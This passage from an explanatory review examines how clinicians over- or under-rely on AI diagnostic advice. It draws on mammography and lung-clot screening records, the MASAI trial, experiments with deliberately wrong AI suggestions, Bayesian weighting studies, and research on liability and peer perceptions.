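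In the German study, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the normal-tagged cases before switching to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and several checks gave similar results, but the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without the AI viewer.

### Lung clots over five years

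Screening studies rarely last long enough for radiologists' habits to change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could observe such changes with the lung-clot program because their records cover five years of use.

Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 97% of the program's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but it could also arise if they trusted both kinds of result equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the program catches 85 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900. A radiologist who made no mistakes would agree with 98% of its negative results and 83% of its positive ones.

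Radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year but 12% by the second, although the program's core functions did not change. If the mix of flagged scans also stayed the same, they either rejected too many flags at first or accepted too many later.

Radiologists would reject fewer of the AI's flags if they learned which ones to trust, or if they became more deferential and accepted false flags too. Hospital pressure to agree with the program, partly out of fear of lawsuits, could also lower the rejection rate. Telling learning from deference would require knowing which flags were correct, but the only diagnosis on record is the one the radiologist made after seeing the AI's result.

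Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they had the program and 10.3% afterward. The program flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18 of every 100 flags should have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. But the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of that size could go unnoticed. More of the later flags may also have been on scans that radiologists would have called positive anyway. Patient deaths stayed roughly level too, but most probably had little to do with how a radiologist handled a flag.

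Repeat scans are another way to check a rejected flag, but the evidence is weak. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days. Among those whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, 65% of second scans were negative according to both the radiologist and the AI, and 31% were positive according to both. The percentages imply a group of about 26 patients. These patients probably came back because something was still wrong, and some may have developed a new clot between scans.

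When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the program did not detect, neither the radiologists nor the program found a clot on 54% of repeat scans. The first diagnosis may still have been correct, because treatment could have cleared the clot.

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the program's flags. The median radiologist rejected about 20% in the first year and none by the fifth. The 5% who disagreed most rejected at least 65% in the first year, at least 30% by the second, and at least about 50% by the fifth.

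Many radiologists saw so few flags that a rejection rate of zero is weak evidence of blind deference. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which works out to about seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags on average would reject none in a year about 40% of the time. Small numbers can also produce rejection rates of 50%, so part of the variation between radiologists is noise.

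The software recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing the report. Those who did this for about a quarter of the flags agreed with 91% of flags. Agreement was 81% among radiologists who almost never looked at the image, and also among those who looked most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who almost never looked bypassed the AI, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it.

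If that is right, two radiologists with the same rejection rate could be making quite different mistakes, or one might be making none. Neglect is more likely among the radiologists who seldom looked at the AI's image. But even they had examined the scan itself, and in 99.7% of cases the typical radiologist had already opened the scan when the alert arrived.

### A trial in which AI decided who should look

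The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In Stockholm, by contrast, the AI provided a separate assessment, and when only the AI flagged a case, the flag went to a discussion where people could dismiss it.

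In MASAI, a high AI score sent the mammogram to a second radiologist whether or not the first one believed the AI. The score therefore affected how carefully the hospital read the image even if no one accepted the AI's diagnosis. Radiologists still decided whether to recall the woman, and they could underweight the AI at that point. The arrangement also reduced the reading workload by 44% in an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, according to de Vries and colleagues.

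MASAI also avoids having to judge rejected flags one by one. The researchers randomly assigned women to the two groups and counted the interval cancers in each. A tumor that the AI flagged but radiologists dismissed would therefore count against the AI group if it caused symptoms before the next screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

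The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% is in the proportion of cancers found at screening rather than as interval cancers. Together with a 12% drop in interval cancers, it implies that radiologists in the AI group found about 29% more cancers at screening. Many of these would otherwise have been found later, some at the next screening, but a few might never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection.

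The trial had no group in which the AI made the final decision, so nobody can calculate how much more radiologists would have gained by weighting its advice correctly. They may have neglected some of that advice and still done better than radiologists without AI. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening.

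### Language models in the clinic

There are far fewer records of how clinicians handle a language model's advice during real visits. One of the largest tests took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, which worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means there is a problem the clinician should review before continuing.

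In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on a study of an AI tool that covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Early in the rollout, clinicians often ended a visit with a red alert from the tool unresolved. They did this less after Penda started coaching them and tracking their responses.

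A clinician may leave an alert unresolved because they know something about the patient that is missing from the notes, so an unresolved alert does not necessarily indicate underreliance. Resolved alerts can also mislead, because adding a missing detail to the notes may turn a red signal green without changing the patient's treatment.

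## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

Hospital records rarely show whether a clinician went along with an AI's error, because nobody knows at the time that it was a mistake. Researchers can study this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Some make up the advice, and others choose cases in which a real program erred. They usually call the result automation bias, but most measure something closer to overreliance. They count how often clinicians are wrong along with the AI, without working out how much weight its advice deserved.

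### Made-up suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI program, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

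| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggested rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow it.

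These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with readings done without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by about 20. If they would have been right 40% of the time, the drop was about 20 points and the gain about 40.

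The same results also show signs of the opposite error. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level still gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also wrong on most of the mammograms with bad suggestions. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, while copying every suggestion would get 28 right. Only the very experienced group did about as well as copying would have.

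### Real mistakes in unusual numbers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI program. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds.

The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer spots with the AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort when the AI failed to mark the right area. This 6% decrease seems too small to explain the whole drop in detection, so readers may also have looked at some of the tumors and dismissed them.

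Another 14 mammograms were of healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged. The readers did better on these with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of the women instead of 21%. This may be because the program showed a score beside each mark, and a reader could reasonably have found a low score reassuring. The program marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and the researchers counted the marks on these mammograms as false alarms. One example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* is a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

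The AI round always came second, so readers may have become less willing to recall women by then. That is probably not the whole explanation, because recall fell more for the missed cancers (32 points) than for the false alarms (18 points).

The choice of cases matters more. The program had correctly flagged 26 of the 40 women with cancer (65%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 without it (70%), so a flag was no evidence of cancer in this test set. Readers had no reason to expect that from a commercial product. Anyone who gave its output the weight it deserves in ordinary screening would have become less accurate.

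Results have been different in experiments where the AI was not made to err more often than usual. The Radiological Society of North America describes one in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at regions that contained tumors.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit and the harm of AI assistance in the same nine radiologists. They looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without a commercial AI program. The program raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

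The three inexperienced radiologists were the most affected. They rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly normal without AI but only 7 with it, and with AI they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots instead of 9. They also found every aneurysm with AI, compared with 69% without it. Many physicians would consider finding about 11 more aneurysms worth 12 more needless scans. The three very experienced radiologists rated 19 of the 30 spots as certainly normal both with and without AI, and their detection of aneurysms hardly changed.

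### Altered advice from ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch errors planted in a chatbot's advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the advice.

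*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, describes scoring much like that of Goh and colleagues. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given altered advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share of leading diagnoses that were correct was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

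Both groups received unaltered advice on three of the six vignettes. If the 14-point loss is an average over all six, and the planted errors affected only the vignettes that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

Part of this loss may come from the lack of correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. For example, a physician who would not have thought of lupus on their own might get the case right with the unaltered advice, which suggests lupus, and wrong with the altered advice, which suggests something else. They would also have gotten it wrong without any AI, so their error adds to the difference between the groups even though they have not overrelied on the AI.

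Testing whether bad advice was worse than none would require a group without AI. The physicians with altered advice scored about the same as the American physicians without ChatGPT in Goh and colleagues' trial, who had a median score of 74%. But we can't settle the question by comparing the two trials, because they involved different physicians in different countries.

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The training did not fully protect them from the errors. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the errors' effect.

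### Hiding the predictions that mislead

One proposed remedy is for the program to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. These are the standard treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), respectively, and any combination of the three conditions can cause acute respiratory failure.

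Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. The researchers had identified 28 of its 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw these predictions along with the rest. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions covered by these 28 predictions.

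| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Accuracy recovered only partly. It was still 7 points lower than without AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one.

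When the AI deferred on heart failure, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially if the AI had just named pneumonia. They had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't mean this, but they may not have kept that in mind. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI deferred among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. These groups also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to compare them reliably.

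The result is also relevant to Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to send some X-rays to radiologists without the AI's prediction. Their calculation assumed that these radiologists would perform as they do when no AI is involved. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did not perform that way, but they saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' proposal would not see any.

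Jabbour and colleagues' main results concern only the 28 misleading predictions, so they don't settle whether withholding predictions also reduces the use of correct advice. It could hardly do so directly in the experiment, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital's program wouldn't have those diagnoses and would have to rely on signs such as its own low confidence. If it withheld predictions that had a 60% chance of being right, it would hide three correct ones for every two wrong ones. Clinicians might also treat the remaining predictions differently once they know that the program sometimes withholds them.

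### Showing where the program looked

Another remedy is to keep showing the prediction and add a heat map of the areas that influenced it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

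Radiologists who saw a shifted rating before making their own decision followed it 36% of the time. Those who had already formed a correct first impression changed it to match the shifted rating 34% of the time. With heat maps, both figures fell to about 17% or 18%.

With heat maps, the radiologists still made some use of the AI. On mammograms with unaltered ratings, they were correct 90.1% of the time with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% unaided. But testing whether heat maps made them reject more correct advice would require comparing these readings with readings of the same mammograms with AI alone. A radiologist who became somewhat more skeptical of every rating could follow fewer wrong ones and still beat their unaided score.

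The experiment may also have overstated how much heat maps help radiologists spot wrong ratings. If the researchers changed the rating but not the heat map, a mammogram with a raised rating could come with a map that showed nothing alarming. When a real program is wrong, its rating and heat map are more likely to agree because they come from the same mistaken analysis. The radiologists were also seeing each mammogram for the third time when they got the heat maps, which could have made the shifted ratings easier to spot.

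### What the rates depend on

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a program in clinical use should be.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Made up | 12 of 40 test mammograms |
| Taib and colleagues | Real | 28 of 60 mammograms |
| Kim and colleagues | Real | 10 of 20 scans |
| Qazi and colleagues | Inserted into ChatGPT's advice | At least 3 of 6 vignettes, in one group |
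| Jabbour and colleagues | Real | About 3 of 6 patients, for at least one condition |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Real ratings, shifted by one category | At least 30% of ratings |

Researchers make the AI wrong more often than it would be in practice because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to study errors that occur once in a hundred. As a result, the experiments measure how often clinicians follow wrong suggestions, but not how often clinicians would encounter them in practice. A radiologist who follows 80% of wrong suggestions makes 24 mistakes that way per 100 cases if 30 suggestions are wrong, and 4 if 5 are.

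Even this calculation assumes that the 80% would stay the same. Clinicians may become wary of an AI if they see it fail repeatedly, or stop checking its answers if they almost never see it fail. They could therefore follow its errors either less or more often in daily use than in an experiment.

Some experiments also give clinicians a misleading picture of the AI's accuracy. Kim and colleagues first showed their radiologists five correct findings to build trust in the program. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the first ten suggestions were right. After ten correct suggestions, someone with no prior opinion of the program should, by a standard rule of probability, put the chance that the next one is right at about 92%. The program was right on 70% of the remaining mammograms. Radiologists who deferred to it were trusting it more than its accuracy justified, but this may have been reasonable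 given the evidence they had.

Planted errors can also be more or less plausible than real ones. Experimenters may alter the AI's rating of a mammogram that any radiologist would find easy, whereas real programs often err on images that confuse people too. Planted errors would then make clinicians seem better at catching mistakes than they are. With a language model, an inserted error may stand out because it clashes with the rest of the answer, or it may be more convincing than the model's usual mistakes because a physician wrote it to mislead colleagues.

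These experiments partly measure how physicians respond to wrong advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How one clinician can make both errors

A clinician can follow many wrong suggestions and still give the AI too little weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in the same people. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made its own errors, with estimates that were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially off on the rest.

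The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumor cells, because one common DNA test needs at least 25%. In about 7% of the readings with AI, someone who had been right unaided gave a wrong final answer when the AI was also wrong. Yet people's own first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's estimates did, even under time pressure, when they relied on the AI more. Overall, the AI made them more accurate.

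Suppose a sample contains 20% tumor cells. The pathologist correctly says 20%, and the AI says 40%. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice. A pathologist who does this ends at 26%, on the wrong side of the cutoff. The experiment would count this as the AI overturning a correct judgment, even though the pathologist gave the AI's estimate less than half as much weight as their own.

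Whether that weight is too low depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI usually are. If the pathologist's estimates are typically off by 20 points and the AI's by 10, and their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the AI 80% of the weight. For this sample, that average would be 36%, which is even further from the truth. The pathologist is therefore neglecting the AI in general, although doing so makes the error smaller for this sample.

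The same is true of yes-or-no diagnoses. Suppose a radiologist calls a disease present when its probability exceeds 50%, and an AI's flag is independent evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by ten. If the radiologist gives their own reading full weight and the AI the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a flag changes a "no" to a "yes" only when the radiologist started above 35%. With correct updating, the cutoff would be 9%. The neglectful radiologist would therefore reject wrong flags in cases that started between 9% and 35%, where the ideal user would follow them, and would score higher in an experiment where every flag is wrong.

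A high rate of following planted errors is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. To detect it, researchers would also need to record clinicians' unaided judgments and include correct advice in realistic proportions.

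## Why experts discount the advice

A radiologist might give an AI too little weight because they overrate their own judgment, because they underrate the AI, or because they discount evidence from any outside source. In terms of the weights in the Grether formula, where 1 is correct, these causes look like this:

| Cause | Weight on own information | Weight on the AI's | Weight on a colleague's |
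|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distrust of the AI | 1 | Below 1 | 1 |
| General discounting of advice | 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |

All three count as automation neglect because the expert gives the AI less weight than their own judgment. But they need different remedies. Proof that a program is accurate could persuade a radiologist who distrusts it, but wouldn't correct one who overrates their own skill at reading scans.

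### Overconfidence or distrust

Suppose a physician's own evidence supports a 25% chance of disease, and an AI then supplies independent evidence that quadruples the odds. The correct updated probability is 57%. A distrustful physician who gives the AI half weight arrives at 40%. An overconfident one who gives the AI full weight but counts their own evidence double arrives at 31%. Both conclude that the disease is probably absent, so their decisions look the same, but without the AI the distrustful physician would say 25% and the overconfident one 10%.

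Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used this kind of difference to separate the two causes in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants were laypeople who judged online whether statements were true. They were right 68.9% of the time without AI and 72.3% of the time when they saw a probability from an AI fact-checker built on GPT-4o. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right about 73.3% of the time.

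The researchers first worked out what probability the participants' own information supported. They used answers from people who knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true. If statements that these people rated 90% likely were true 75% of the time, their information supported a probability of 75%, not 90%.

They then looked at people who saw the AI's probability. They assumed that, among statements to which the AI gave the same probability, people with stronger evidence of their own for "true" gave higher answers. This let them estimate how people combined their own evidence, at any strength, with any AI prediction, and compare the result with correct updating.

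Participants responded far too strongly to their own information but almost correctly to the AI's. Responding correctly to both would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. Participants also spent less time on a statement when the AI gave a high-confidence answer, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

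In the Grether formula, these participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.88. Both groups favored their own information, the laypeople because they overrated themselves and the radiologists because they underrated the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

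That is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method. The fact-checking analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone who puts in the same effort has equally good information and updates their beliefs in the same way.

The radiologists could still be overconfident with a weight of 0.88 on their own information, because the formula uses their unaided answers to represent that information. A radiologist who says 10% when the evidence supports 25%, and then sticks to 10%, gets a weight of 1. If the radiologists were making this error, adjusting their unaided answers to match how often the expert panel found disease should have raised the weight above 1. It lowered the weight to 0.64, so on average they were not overconfident in this sense. They tended to overstate the chance of disease, so when they thought a patient was probably healthy,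 their evidence for that was often stronger than they realized.

Some individual radiologists may still have been overconfident. Martin measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and the share of answers they got right. A radiologist who is 95% sure on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from AI. That difference is about as large as the average gain. The result was nearly the same for the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI.

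One plausible reason is that people who know how often they are wrong are better at judging when to defer. But the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. When Martin used a measure that does, overconfident radiologists gained less, but the difference could have been due to chance. The relationship also weakened under another common measure of how realistic someone's confidence is. Because radiologists' realism about their abilities was not randomly assigned, it is unclear whether teaching them to be more realistic would help.

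### Discounting anyone's evidence

People may give an AI's evidence too little weight because they did not find it themselves. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Learning from Others* with a task that takes no expertise. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, after they and a partner had each drawn some balls and put them back. A partner's draws were just as informative as a participant's own, so participants had no reason to weight them differently.

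Participants nevertheless responded less to their partner's draws. The researchers ran two experiments in Chennai, India, with 500 and 292 people, and a third online with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States.

| How participants learned of the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|
| Talking with the partner | 54% |
| Being told by the experimenter | 87% |
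| Being told, then talking with the partner | 46% |
| Sitting beside the partner and watching | 41% |
| Seeing them on a screen, online | 17% |

Distrust is an unlikely explanation, since people discounted draws they had watched. Overconfidence is also unlikely, because drawing balls from an urn takes no skill.

In the online experiment, 77% of participants said they had treated both sets of draws the same, yet those participants still responded 15% less to their partner's. Few radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment called the AI inaccurate, so they may also have underweighted it without noticing.

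People seem to give their own information more weight partly because they acted to get it. Online participants normally clicked a button to make their own draws, while their partner's draws simply appeared on the screen. When their own draws appeared the same way, the difference shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. A radiologist searches an image for signs of disease, while the AI's probability simply appears beside it. If the same mechanism applies, radiologists might give the AI more weight when they have to do something to uncover its evidence.

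Conlon and colleagues say their findings might apply to medical experts who use AI, but they did not test such experts. Judging by their weights, the radiologists responded about 70% less to the AI's evidence than to their own. That falls within the range in the table, but it is four times the figure for the online participants, who were better educated than those in Chennai. A general habit could therefore account for much of the radiologists' neglect or only a small part of it.

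Researchers can test for distrust of AI specifically by giving physicians identical advice and changing only its supposed source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran this test with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from an AI and the other half thought it came from an experienced radiologist.

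Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. But the label made no detectable difference to their diagnoses, or to those of the other physicians. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label. About 28% of radiologists were wrong on both X-rays that came with bad advice, and another 28% were right on both.

Gaube and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that radiologists reject advice mainly because a machine gave it. In Stockholm, radiologists acted on an AI's flags much less often than on a colleague's, but the AI and the colleagues had flagged different mammograms. Gaube and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only its label. Their estimates were imprecise, so they could have missed a modest effect of the label. They also had no group without advice, so they couldn't measure whether physicians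 gave it too little weight under both labels. Participants saw the advice along with the X-ray, so they may have been less attached to their own opinion than a radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis.

### Advice without reasons

Unlike a colleague who disagrees about a scan, many AI programs can't point to the suspicious spot and explain what is wrong with it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists dealt with this in three departments of a large American hospital. One department looked for lung cancer, another looked for breast cancer, and the third estimated children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs and came without an explanation.

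Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. One radiologist, puzzled by three marks, investigated them, then accepted two and rejected one.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." They read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes each, and years of unexplained marks had convinced them that the program added little.

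The bone-age radiologists had been enthusiastic about their program, but they struggled to check its answers. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image per year of age. The program gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists could not tell how it had arrived at the extra months. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same two images again and rarely changed their minds.

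All three programs were similarly opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only one department used the results. Lebovitz and colleagues also point to differences in whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how many ways they had to examine a disputed image. For example, radiologists can look at a suspicious spot in many views on a lung CT scan but have only one view on a hand X-ray.

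The field study also can't show that the breast and bone-age radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI, because the researchers had no record of how patients fared. If the breast program marked as many healthy areas as other software of its generation, dismissing most of its marks was sensible.

Language models can give reasons for a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these reasons help. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

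Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of five produced no clear improvement over working without AI.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where its output was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI made the most difference, so it could have missed a real benefit.

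Opacity does not seem to have been a major cause of neglect here. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were right, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 90.8% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 90.1% with the short output. They already accepted most of these diagnoses without the reasoning, so it had little neglect to correct. The clearest gain came when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake. Radiologists then accepted 94.0% of diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the short output.

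Spitzer and colleagues think reasoning helps because it lets radiologists check the AI's answer. The comparison with the list of five supports this: radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's top choice 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, while those who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. But those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at catching mistakes. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

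### Lawsuits

Fear of being sued could make radiologists follow or ignore an AI's advice, depending on what the advice is. Studies so far, which use members of the public as mock jurors, mostly indicate that rejecting an AI's warning is legally risky.

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

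A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to accept the AI's flags, including some that deserve rejection. Fear of liability therefore can't easily explain why radiologists dismiss flags, though it could explain why they overrule an AI's all-clear. Half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with the AI offers limited protection if the patient turns out to be sick. This fear may be one reason German radiologists recalled women whose mammograms an AI had classified as normal.

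Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew that the AI makes mistakes. Among those who heard how often the program's negative results are wrong, only a third sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

A radiologist can also reduce the risk without accepting the AI's finding. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once or read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and still found nothing. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist after a single reading and 53% after two. This gives radiologists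 a reason to read a scan twice, whatever they then decide, but each extra reading takes time.

Legal pressure may also favor following the AI in treatment decisions. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability than they think* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. The legal scholars who ran it concluded that physicians who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people assume.

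Mock jurors read a short summary and answer alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages may not hold in a courtroom. The brain-bleed studies also covered only missed disease, not cases where a radiologist accepted an AI's false positive and put a healthy patient through a harmful procedure. None of these studies measured whether radiologists change their diagnoses because they fear such verdicts.

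### What colleagues think

Clinicians may discount AI advice to protect their reputation. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes, then rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main decision-making tool.

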